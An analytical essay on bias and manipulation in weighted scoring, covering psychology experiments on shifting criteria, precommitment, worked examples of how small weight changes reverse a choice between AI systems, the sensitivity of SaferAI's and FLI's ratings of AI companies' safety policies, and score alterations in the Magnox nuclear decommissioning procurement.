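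Marttunen and colleagues looked for these biases in the criteria and weights from 61 real environmental and energy decisions, whereas most earlier researchers had studied students making imaginary choices in the laboratory. They found no evidence of equalising bias, but the way the criteria were grouped did seem to influence the weights, especially when some groups had more criteria than others.

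These results don't rule out the flattening that Rezaei and colleagues describe, since weights can be too close together without being equal. In the comparison across cases, a link between the number of parts and the weight isn't necessarily a bias, because analysts may divide a criterion into many parts when it is important. The experiments are therefore better evidence of cause, although the 61 cases better reflect what happens in real decisions.

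People can also give too much weight to a convenient stand-in for what they care about. In a 1987 experiment on pollution control, participants gave more weight to the level of emissions than their concern about the resulting illness justified. A committee assessing an AI system could make the same mistake with the number of safety tests it has passed, which matters only as a sign of how much harm the system will cause.

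### Changing the criteria to suit the candidate

The errors described so far can occur even when nobody wants a particular result. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether people redefine a job's requirements so that their preferred candidate is the best qualified.

In Uhlmann and Cohen's first experiment, 73 participants evaluated applicants for police chief. An applicant could be streetwise, with experience of tough neighbourhoods, or well educated, with administrative skills. The researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of strengths. Participants rated the applicants' qualities, said how important each quality was for the job and judged whether each applicant should be hired.

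Participants saw the woman as no less streetwise or educated than a man with the same description. But they rated whatever strengths the man had as more important for a police chief, and did not do the same for the woman. Participants who were more confident in their own objectivity showed more of this bias, so a committee member's sincere assurance of objectivity may be worth very little.

The second experiment, with 112 participants, used a job associated with women, professor of women's studies. This time participants shifted the criteria towards the female applicant.

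The third experiment used the police chief's job again, with 117 participants. Some said which qualities mattered before they learned the applicant's sex, and others did so afterwards. The table shows how favourably male participants rated the applicants.

| Male participants | Male applicant | Female applicant | Man's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not fixed the criteria | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
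| Had fixed the criteria first | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

The man's advantage disappeared when participants had to fix their criteria first. This is the classic evidence for precommitment, and the design suits the question well because the participants differed only in when they had to state their criteria. But each average comes from a few dozen people at most, so another sample could easily have produced quite different averages.

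Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, reported a similar pattern in six studies of hiring and university admissions. People who favoured a candidate because of sex or race inflated the relative value of whatever qualifications that candidate had. Norton and colleagues call this casuistry, which means using respectable reasons to justify a choice made on other grounds. They argue that it makes people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

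Weighted scoring can be biased even when the score on every criterion is fair. Committee members could agree exactly on how accurate and how safe two AI systems are but still favour a familiar supplier by deciding that its strengths matter most, and a check of the scores alone would not reveal this.

### Weights that drift while people decide

People can also shift weights without favouring a group. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a choice between two imaginary jobs. One had a short commute and a private office. The other had a higher salary and more holiday, but a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. Before they knew about the offers, the students had rated how desirable each feature was and how much commuting, office space, holiday and salary mattered.

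Simon and colleagues then made one job, picked at random, more attractive by placing it in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Location should not affect how much a private office is worth. Yet after choosing, students rated the other features of their chosen job as more desirable than before, and those of the rejected job as less desirable. Their importance ratings for commute, office and holiday also shifted in favour of the chosen job, but those for salary did not.

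This could be rationalisation after the event, so a second experiment measured the ratings before anyone had committed. Another 80 students considered the same two jobs without the difference in location. They were told to wait before deciding because a corporation might buy one of the companies and cancel its vacancies. While they waited, they rated the features again and then said which job they were leaning towards.

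The table combines each feature's desirability and importance into one number. Higher numbers favour the job with the short commute and private office, and lower numbers favour the job with the better salary and holiday.

| Final choice | Before the offers | While waiting | After deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better salary and holiday | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Short commute and private office | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

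Students who chose the better salary had already moved most of the way towards that job while they were waiting. For the other group, the change before they committed was too small to distinguish from chance, and commuting was the only feature whose importance changed reliably. This is decent evidence that weights can drift before a decision, but the evidence that they change by the end of one is stronger.

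The second experiment also has a weakness that the first largely avoids. People's tastes vary a little from day to day, so ratings made just before a choice should match it better than older ratings, even if the choice has no effect on the ratings. Such chance variation can't easily explain the first experiment, where a randomly assigned location influenced what most students chose. When the job with the short commute was in the lively area, 92% took it, but when it was not, 72% chose the other job.

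If the drift is real, asking a committee for its weights late in the process is a mistake even when everyone is honest. Members who have tried both AI systems for a month may already have a favourite, and they may sincerely report weights that support it. In the first experiment, the students rated their confidence in their choices at more than 4 out of 5, although the offers had been designed to be closely matched apart from location.

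### What a larger replication found

Uhlmann later helped to retest his findings. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated the first police chief experiment in a much larger study. The study also drew on a 2007 experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen, in which making people feel objective had increased their bias against women.

The original results did not replicate. Male participants slightly favoured the female applicant, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which criteria participants considered important. Making men feel objective increased their preference for the female applicant, the opposite of the 2007 result.

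This result contradicted most forecasts. Tierney and colleagues had asked 194 researchers to predict the results, and 184 expected men to discriminate against the woman. The average forecast was an advantage for the man of 0.36 standard deviations.

Attitudes may have changed in 15 years. Men may also have guessed the study's purpose and tried not to look sexist, and participants who had taken part in similar studies did favour the woman more. It is also possible that the pattern in the original experiments, which had small samples, was mostly chance. The replication can't fully separate these explanations.

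One result offers at most weak support for the idea that people shift criteria towards a favourite. Participants who considered themselves especially objective put more emphasis on qualities that the female applicant had, so their criteria and their preference moved in the same direction. But this pattern appeared in only part of the sample and was the opposite of the original prediction, and the study found no general shift in criteria.

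Tierney and colleagues repeated the first of the three 2005 experiments, but not the one in which people fixed their criteria in advance. The 1.53-point advantage disappeared in that experiment, but that is still a single small result, and the bias that precommitment seemed to remove is now in doubt. This result shouldn't be the main argument for precommitment.

### A separate test of precommitment

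Better evidence comes from research on how people judge scientific studies. In an experiment in Ebersole's dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies of whether children do better with care at home or in day care. The studies used two methods. One randomly assigned children to home care or day care, and the other compared children who were statistically similar. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before learning what the studies had found.

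Participants who had not committed to a method tended to reject the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs. Those who had committed first showed no link between their beliefs and their judgments of the methods, and they changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. The sample was large, and Ebersole registered the predictions about precommitment in advance, so this is considerably stronger evidence than the third police chief experiment.

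But the experiment was more about expectations than wishes. In an earlier study, people who believed home care was better but planned to use day care had favoured whichever method made day care look good. Tierney and colleagues found the reverse in Ebersole's data, where people whose hopes and beliefs conflicted judged the studies according to their beliefs. There was therefore no wishful thinking for precommitment to remove, so the experiment can't show whether precommitment would prevent it in a manager who badly wants a product to launch.

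Removing the influence of prior beliefs doesn't always improve a decision. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it. If a new test suggests that a well-studied AI system is suddenly harmless, it is sensible to check the test before accepting the result. An evaluator can commit in advance to run the same checks on every surprising result, whether it is good or bad for the company.

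In Ebersole's other experiments, participants solved difficult anagrams and reported how well they had expected to do, either before or after the task. Those who reported afterward gave "predictions" closer to their actual results and changed their opinions of their own verbal ability less. With little extra effort, AI evaluators could also write down the score they expect before each test. A surprising result would then be harder to dismiss as what everyone had expected.

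In Roy and colleagues' contest on attractive applicants, writing a rule first also reduced bias but not mistakes. Together with Ebersole's result, this supports precommitment as a way to reduce bias, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is good.

### Finding the smallest change that reverses a result

People can also deliberately choose weights that favour a particular option. Decision analysts call this strategic weight manipulation and treat it as the mathematical problem of finding the smallest change in the weights that puts a chosen option first, given the scores. A bibliography of research on multicriteria analysis lists *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2018), along with work on minimising the cost of manipulation and on preventing it.

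Let w₁ to wₙ be the original weights, v₁ to vₙ the new ones, and sᵢⱼ the score of option i on criterion j. One simple version of the problem, for a favourite k, is to minimise

|v₁ − w₁| + |v₂ − w₂| + … + |vₙ − wₙ|

subject to

v₁sₖ₁ + v₂sₖ₂ + … + vₙsₖₙ ≥ v₁sᵢ₁ + v₂sᵢ₂ + … + vₙsᵢₙ for every other option i

with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. Ordinary spreadsheet software can solve this. With two criteria, it takes only a little algebra.

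This example adds a third option, C, to options A and B from the earlier example of rescaling. The committee weights safeguards and benefit at 0.5 each.

| Option | Safeguards | Benefit | Total at 0.50 and 0.50 | Total at 0.42 and 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 75.0 | **77.4** |
| B | 80 | 75 | **77.5** | 77.1 |
| C | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | 73.7 |

If w is the weight on safeguards, the totals are

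A = 60w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 30w

B = 80w + 75(1 − w) = 75 + 5w

C = 65w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 15w

A and B tie when 90 − 30w = 75 + 5w, which gives a safeguards weight w of 15/35, or about 0.43. Someone who wants A to win can start from a weight of 0.50 and move only about 0.07 from safeguards to benefit. A committee member could defend a safeguards weight of 0.42, which puts A ahead, as easily as 0.50.

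No set of weights puts C first, because C beats A only if w is above 0.67 and beats B only if w is below 0.25. Yet C isn't an obviously bad choice, since neither A nor B is better than C on both criteria. Someone determined to have C would need to change the scores, the scales or the criteria.

With two options and more than two criteria, the cheapest method is to take weight from the criterion where the favourite is furthest behind and add it where the favourite is furthest ahead. At the hospital, System A trails by 40 points on safeguards and leads by 30 on accuracy. Each 0.01 of weight moved from safeguards to accuracy improves its position by 0.7 points. It starts nine points behind, so the shift it needs is

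9 / (40 + 30) ≈ 0.13

System A ties when the weight on safeguards falls from 0.50 to about 0.37 and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.30 to about 0.43. The medical director shifted 0.20, more than the roughly 0.13 needed for a tie.

In the anchoring example, an honest member's weight on safeguards fell from 0.50 to 0.40 only because the method started at 100 points. So an outsider who sees only the final weights can't reliably tell a manipulator from someone who adjusted too little. The dates and earlier drafts would help more because they show whether the weights changed after the totals were known.

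Averaging the weights of several people gives limited protection against manipulation. Suppose five members set the weight on safeguards in the table above, and four of them say 0.5. The fifth can put A first by saying 0.14, which brings the average down to 0.428. If the committee used the median, the weight would stay at 0.5, and the fifth member would need at least two allies to change it. But the weight would also stay at 0.5 if the fifth member had a good reason for an unusual answer.

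The same calculation can serve as a sensitivity analysis. A committee can publish its result along with the smallest change in weights that would reverse it. If a change of 0.07 is enough, A and B are close and the choice depends on a fine judgment about priorities.

### What precommitment blocks and what it leaves open

Precommitment stops the medical director from calculating how far the weights must shift to favor a preferred option and then shifting them. The committee has to record its weights where nobody can quietly edit them, and it has to record only one set, because a director who files three rubrics in advance can later produce the most convenient one.

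Timing matters as much as record-keeping. Fixing weights before seeing the totals prevents the simplest manipulation, but someone who has seen the individual scores can work out the totals on a spreadsheet. Fixing weights before anyone scores the systems is better, but people who know the options can still guess how they will score. The director may already know that System A writes accurate drafts and that System B has cautious safeguards, and could favor System A by arguing for a high weight on accuracy months before the first test.

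AI developers have this problem with their own models. A team that sets its thresholds a week before the final evaluation may have spent months looking at results from earlier versions. The thresholds would be more convincing if the team set them before training started, or if people who had not seen the early results set them.

Choosing the criteria is another way to influence the outcome in advance. Suppose the director persuades the committee to add fluency, with a weight of 0.2, and reduces the other three weights in proportion. If System A later scores 95 for fluency and System B scores 55, the totals become

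System A: 0.8 × 61 + 0.2 × 95 = 67.8

System B: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67.0

System A wins, even though the committee fixed every weight in advance and kept the relative weights of the original criteria the same. Fluency might be a good criterion. The committee can judge its merit more fairly if it asks nurses and patients for criteria before it knows which suppliers will bid, and invites people who favour different systems to challenge the list.

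Assessors can also favour a system through the scores they give it. Even with the original weights locked, an assessor who raises System A's safeguards score from 40 to 60 adds 10 points to its total and puts it ahead by 71 to 70. Officials have altered scores in real procurements. Hiding the weights from assessors until they submit their scores makes it harder for them to know how large an increase a favourite needs, but they can still score it generously on every criterion.

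A committee should sometimes change its criteria after committing to them. If testing reveals that System B occasionally sends one patient's details to another, and no criterion covers that danger, it would be foolish to ignore it for the sake of consistency. The committee can add a criterion, test both systems for the fault and publish the totals with and without it. Readers can then see whether the change decided the result and judge whether the reason for it was good enough.

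## Weighted ratings of AI companies' safety policies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, publishes its criteria, weights and scores, so anyone can calculate how small a change in the weights would reverse its ranking. Its December 2025 study, which it later revised, scores the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Totals range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The finding that totals are low is much more reliable than the order of the top companies.

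### How SaferAI scores a policy

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the company.

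Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores. A policy gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for only acknowledging it, 25% for a partial answer with few details and 50% for a reasonable answer with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly thorough answers.

One criterion is whether a company describes the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but no limit for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

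The total is mostly a weighted average, but on some criteria SaferAI takes the higher of two scores. For example, the score for outside verification of a company's security measures can replace the score for the company's own description and proof of them, so good verification can make up completely for thin documentation.

For SaferAI's ratings, one researcher drafted the scores for three dimensions and another drafted those for governance. Two more reviewed every score, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between people who had scored the policies separately. SaferAI accepts that reasonable people could disagree about whether a policy addresses something "partially" or "moderately". It published more than 100,000 words of reasons for the scores and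 suggested improvements, with quotations from the policies, so a company or reader can dispute a particular score.

### "Will" and "may"

SaferAI gives a lower score to a company that says it "may" do something than to one that says it "will". This affects many of the results, because most policies use discretionary language about the most important decisions, including when to pause development. OpenAI's policy leaves its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

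Two companies loosened the wording of their safety policies while SaferAI was working on the study. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but its August policy says "we may notify". Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases as it tested its models and revised its view of the threats. The next version of its policy allows updates "if deemed necessary".

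SaferAI doesn't assume that these companies became less careful in practice. It distinguishes two purposes a policy can serve. A company still learning which safeguards work may need room to change its mind, and a rigid promise could distort its judgment of the risk. But regulators and members of the public need to know what the company will do if they want to hold it to its word. By scoring "may" below "will", SaferAI prioritizes accountability. That value judgment is defensible, but it affects scores throughout the ratings and isn't shown in the weights.

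### Which results survive different weights

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on giving the four dimensions equal weight.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | SaferAI's weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 25% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 25% | 20% |
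| **Anthropic's total** | | | **34.25** | **32.1** |
| **OpenAI's total** | | | **33.25** | **32.6** |

With SaferAI's weights, the totals are

Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25

OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4 = 33.25

With the alternative weights, they are

Anthropic: 0.3 × 26 + 0.3 × 21 + 0.2 × 41 + 0.2 × 49 = 32.1

OpenAI: 0.3 × 32 + 0.3 × 28 + 0.2 × 38 + 0.2 × 35 = 32.6

Someone could easily defend the alternative weights by arguing that a company can't treat a risk it hasn't identified or understood. An even smaller change would produce a tie. Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance and trails by 7 on analysis, so it would be enough to move 1 / (14 + 7), or about 5%, of the total weight from governance to analysis.

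Anthropic's lead also depends on which questions SaferAI asked. Half of SaferAI's oversight score depends on whether the board has a committee that oversees risk, and half on whether another body also oversees the company's decisions. OpenAI scored 90% on the first question and 0% on the second. Anthropic scored 25% on the first and 75% on the second, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust receives the company's safety reports. The second question adds 1.9 points to Anthropic's total, nearly twice its lead. If SaferAI had based the whole oversight score on the board committee question, OpenAI would have led by 35.5 to 33.0.

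These two companies' lead over the rest depends much less on the weights. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other companies on all four dimensions, so it stays ahead of them under any weighting. Apart from Anthropic, the one exception is G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, which could overtake OpenAI only if governance carried more than three-quarters of the weight. Anthropic scores higher than G42 on every dimension.

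Every company's total would also stay below 50% under any weighting, because no company reaches 50% on any of the four dimensions. But how low the scores are depends on the standard SaferAI chose, which it describes as aspirational. All 12 companies scored 0% on some criteria, such as promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. These zeros lower every total without affecting the ranking. A total of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company is a third of the way to being safe.

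SaferAI's "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, is a better guide to what companies could do now. It is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, perhaps because companies can borrow practices such as internal audits from banking and aviation.

SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third overall with 24% and second on governance. SaferAI discloses this, but G42's rank warrants caution because a company will naturally do well if its advisers also wrote the test. The conflict makes little difference to the peer ceiling. G42 is the sole top scorer on only three criteria, and leaving it out would lower the ceiling by about 1.5 points.

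The ranking is also out of date. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI's study puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21.25 to 20.5 before rounding. Other raters put Google DeepMind ahead, sometimes by a lot.

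Outside ratings of safety policies are a recent idea. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed grading policies from A to F on seven criteria, but didn't grade any. Only four companies had published such a policy at the time.

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, covered what companies do as well as what they promise. He weighted its criteria and categories by how important he thought they were for safety. The planning category covered preparation for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon and prove hard to control. In July 2025, he gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14%, and OpenAI and Meta 0% each. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

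The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader still, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from safety research to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected the evidence. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, so the index combines holistic judgment with a mechanical average.

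| Rating | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Written policies | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Safety practices generally | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | Policies domain only | D+ | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Policies domain only | C+ | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Policies domain only | C | C− |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | All six domains | C | D+ |

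SaferAI attributes the difference to what each rater measures. Its own study covers only written commitments, and Meta's are more explicit than Google DeepMind's in some areas. Meta scored 41% to Google DeepMind's 13% for modelling how risks could lead to harm, and 63% to 10% for looking for new risks after release. Google DeepMind lost points for wording that left it discretion. AI Lab Watch and the index also give credit for work outside the policy, such as safety research and published test results.

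This probably explains most of the 15-point gap on AI Lab Watch, but not all of the disagreement. The index's experts also put Google DeepMind ahead in its separate domain for safety policies in the last two editions. In July 2026 they praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", much as SaferAI had, but criticised its coverage of chemical and biological risks. They also credited Google DeepMind for linking its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The experts weighed some of the same strengths differently from SaferAI.

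A small change in the weights would also reverse SaferAI's own ranking of the two. Google DeepMind leads by seven points on risk treatment and trails by six on risk analysis, so moving about 6% of the total weight from analysis to treatment would put it ahead.

### How independent the two ratings are

The index would be a stronger check on SaferAI's results if it had started from different material. In July 2025, the institute published evidence sheets with percentage scores for five companies. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) and its companion sheets, *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), use essentially SaferAI's criteria and the same weights for individual questions, which strongly suggests that the scores also came from SaferAI.

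The Future of Life Institute gave both Meta and Google DeepMind a D+ for their policies, even though Meta led by 33% to 17% on identification and by 36% to 31% on analysis, and trailed by only a point on governance. The experts did not simply copy those numbers into grades. Google DeepMind may have made up the difference on risk treatment, or the experts may have weighted the evidence in their own way.

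By July 2026, the institute was still using SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left all the scoring to its own experts. The two ratings are therefore partly independent. Agreement that a company's thresholds are vague would reflect the judgment of two groups of people, but both groups could miss a problem that falls outside SaferAI's criteria.

### The case for publishing scores

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw AI Lab Watch as a collection of information. A reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Oliver Habryka, who worked on the site's design, added that the numbers helped people find where to look in what would otherwise be a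 huge amount of prose.

Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. This is a fair challenge to any total, but less so to a score on a single criterion with a written reason. A company can't do much with a total of 16%, but if SaferAI gives it 0% for internal audits, it can point to a passage that SaferAI missed or start doing audits.

The index is harder for outsiders to check. The institute publishes its evidence and many of the experts' comments, but it keeps individual grades confidential and sets no fixed weights within a domain, so outsiders cannot calculate which indicator lowered a company's grade. But experts can respond to combinations of facts that a fixed formula would not account for, such as a good whistleblowing policy at a company that punishes dissent.

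Repeated ratings can also show whether companies are improving, provided the test stays the same. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed for this reason, but even a small change can matter. In the July 2025 sheets, one criterion was whether a company described its risk tolerance for "most" risks, and Meta scored 90%. In SaferAI's December study, the wording was "all" risks, and Meta scored 75%, although SaferAI reports policy changes during its analysis only at xAI and Google DeepMind.

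Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI an overall score of 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. Seven months later, the score was 2.28 and the table of grades showed a C, though the text of the same edition still called it a C+. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert, so the 0.03 drop is almost no evidence of a change at OpenAI.

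Anthropic's grade for its policy rose from C+ to B− in July 2026, even though one expert wrote in the same edition that the company's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts may have thought that better audits and risk reports outweighed that retreat, but readers can't tell because the weights are discretionary and the experts' grades are confidential.

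### Whether the ratings reward paperwork

SaferAI checks whether a policy includes a process, not how good the process is. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, after devoting nearly three pages to details such as its encryption standards. A company with better security could score lower if it kept the details private.

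The scores also don't show whether companies keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although it had committed to sharing them. SaferAI still gave xAI 58% for risk culture, the second-highest score, partly because its policy protects whistleblowers and mentions surveying employees. The index's experts, who had later and broader evidence, found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave it an F for governance. Culture makes up only 2.5% of SaferAI's total, so it contributed less than 1.5 points to xAI's overall score of 16%, but someone reading the culture score alone could easily be misled.

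SaferAI acknowledges these limits and warns that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. It defends its ratings by arguing that a policy should show outsiders what a company intends to do, so a company that keeps good practices secret deserves a low score for its policy. This argument is convincing as long as people read the score as a grade for the document, but it doesn't support using the score to rank companies by safety.

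The law can make a safety policy's wording matter more. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published commitments. A company that changes "may" to "will" therefore raises its score but also risks a fine if it breaks the commitment. That risk gives a cautious legal department a reason to change "will" back to "may", though a rating that penalises vague language at least makes the change visible.

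### Whether companies respond

Some companies improved their policies after poor ratings, but it is hard to show that the ratings were the reason. Meta's policy grade rose from D+ in December 2025 to C− in July 2026, after it published a more detailed policy, and its overall rank rose from sixth to fourth. The institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so regulation could explain the improvement just as well. G42 is the clearest case of a rater influencing a policy, but there the rater, SaferAI, helped write the policy.

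By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, the opposite of what raters wanted. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change, which outsiders can at least examine, but low scores had not led it to keep the promise.

Ratings may have more influence on what companies disclose. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual rating of AI companies' openness, explicitly aims to encourage companies to be more transparent. The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Five of the nine answered in 2026, and Meta and Google DeepMind used it to share details of their whistleblowing policies. xAI didn't respond, for the first time since the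 institute's index began. Answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade slightly just by responding.

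## Public decisions in which scores were altered, withheld or ignored

SaferAI publishes its scores and weights, so anyone can recalculate its ranking. Governments have used weighted scoring for much longer, to award contracts, close hospital units and hand out grants, but they often don't publish their calculations. Some of the people who lost out have gone to court or asked for an audit. The rulings and reports of judges and auditors who obtained the working papers are some of the best evidence of how officials misuse scoring.

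### The dispute over who sets the criteria and weights

Dobes and Bennett, two economists at the Australian National University, argue in *Multicriteria Analysis and the Emperor's new clothes* that multicriteria analysis invites manipulation at every step. There is no theory for deciding which criteria to include, so analysts choose for themselves. If they ask "key stakeholders" instead, people with an interest in the project will pick criteria that suit them, and people with less influence may never hear about it. The same problems apply to the scores and weights. A busy minister who then sees a total of +140 may conclude that the project scored highly and approve it.

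Dobes and Bennett describe a focus group held in Canberra in November 2009 to set weights for the environmental effects of building materials. Afterward it became clear that none of the participants, mostly public servants and consultants, had understood categories such as "terrestrial eco-toxicity". The list of criteria also omitted the cost of the materials. This is one anecdote, but it shows that people can assign exact weights to categories they don't understand.

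They also object that a weighted total sets implicit prices. In their invented example of a conservation project, vegetation and cost have equal weights, which they take to mean that saving 1,500 hectares is worth $14,000. The price also depends on the scores, but anyone who has both the scores and the weights can work it out. A total can only rank similar projects, so a government can't use it to decide whether any of them is worth doing.

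Dobes and Bennett prefer cost-benefit analysis, which values each effect in money to test whether the benefits exceed the costs. They say its results are broadly the same whoever does the work, though they offer no test of this and accept that the method has conceptual problems of its own. Cost-benefit analysts have an established theory to guide them, but when nobody can convincingly price an effect, such as a loss of trust in a public service, they too have to decide whether to guess its value or leave it out.

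The British government's 2009 manual on multicriteria analysis defends the method as more open than informal judgment, because people can see, question and change the criteria, scores and weights, and the record leaves an audit trail. This defence is fair but limited, since it does not compare the method with cost-benefit analysis. A minister who cares mainly about jobs will favour them with or without formal scoring, but explicit weights let other people see how much priority jobs received.

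That defence works only if other people can see the spreadsheet. Dobes and Bennett report that even public servants in other agencies can rarely examine these analyses. Academics asked without success for the analysis behind the Sugarloaf pipeline, which takes water from farmland along the Goulburn River to Melbourne.

British policy on public spending partly meets the critics' demands. The Government Analysis Function allows multicriteria analysis only for cutting a long list of options down to a shortlist. Officials must then compare the shortlisted options using cost-benefit analysis or cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares what different options cost to achieve a given result. The Function says multicriteria analysis fits best with these methods when officials score only the benefits they can't value in money.

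The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping experts' evidence separate from other people's preferences. To guard against biased participants, it also recommends that the person running the workshop ask anyone whose view looks unduly biased how it relates to the organisation's objectives, and that a reviewer from outside the programme check the work. These precautions should help against a biased participant, but they are weaker against an official who commissioned the analysis and wants a particular answer, because that official chooses the analyst and arranges for the reviewer.

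### The Magnox contract

In 2012 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body that cleans up Britain's old nuclear sites, opened a competition for a contract to run 12 of them. Ten were Magnox power stations, an early British design. The contract could last about 14 years, and the NDA limited funding for the first seven years to about £4.2 billion. In March 2014 it told Reactor Site Solutions, a consortium of EnergySolutions and Bechtel, that it had lost to the Cavendish Fluor Partnership by 85.42% to 86.48%. EnergySolutions sued, and Mr Justice Fraser (2016) reviewed the disputed scores one at a time in *Energysolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*.

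The NDA's official procedure for scoring bids was careful. It divided each bid into sections, and each section into separate requirements. Three experts were to read a section independently, then meet to agree a score for each requirement, up to a maximum of 5. Some requirements also had a minimum standard, and a bidder that fell below it could be disqualified. Once all three experts had signed off a section, an administrator was to lock it in the scoring software. The NDA would then apply its weights to turn the scores into a percentage.

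In practice, officials unlocked sections and changed scores. Some changes followed unrecorded conversations with the head of the competition, who did not score the disputed sections. Others followed a review by the NDA's law firm. On one requirement about suppliers, the experts first gave Cavendish Fluor a 1, which would have disqualified it. The score became a 4 after one of them spoke to the head of the competition.

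On another requirement, the experts decided that Cavendish Fluor had failed, then reversed their view after a conversation that neither participant could recall in court. When the lead expert emailed to ask for the section to be reopened, the head of the competition replied, "Thanks for making me aware of this situation". Fraser found this reply misleading because the head of the competition already knew about the problem and had been central to solving it.

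The experts also held the bidders to different standards. In the section on the Dungeness power station, neither bidder listed two pieces of equipment as key critical assets. Reactor Site Solutions got a 1 for the omission, while Cavendish Fluor got a 3. The expert who scored the most sections told the court he did not have to be consistent, because "that wasn't in the scoring criteria". Before the trial, the NDA conceded that the losing consortium deserved a 5 on two requirements where it had been given a 1.

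The Supreme Court later summarised the result of correcting the scores, in a judgment available as vLex's *EnergySolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*.

| | Cavendish Fluor (won) | Reactor Site Solutions (lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Score the NDA gave | 86.48% | 85.42% |
| Score after the court's corrections | 85.56% | 91.48% |
| Change | −0.92 | +6.06 |

Most of the seven-point swing came from raising the loser's score. Fraser also found that Cavendish Fluor should have been disqualified for failing two of the minimum requirements. Nobody had changed the weights, so a sensitivity analysis that varied only the weights would not have revealed the problem. At most, it would have shown the NDA that a lead of 1.06 points was fragile.

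Fraser concluded that the head of the NDA's competition had meant to keep the permanent record as small as possible, and that fear of a legal challenge caused much of the secrecy. A draft of the NDA's training slides told evaluators to shred their handwritten notes. The NDA pointed out that the final version dropped this instruction, but the head of the competition still described not taking extra notes as one of the "rules".

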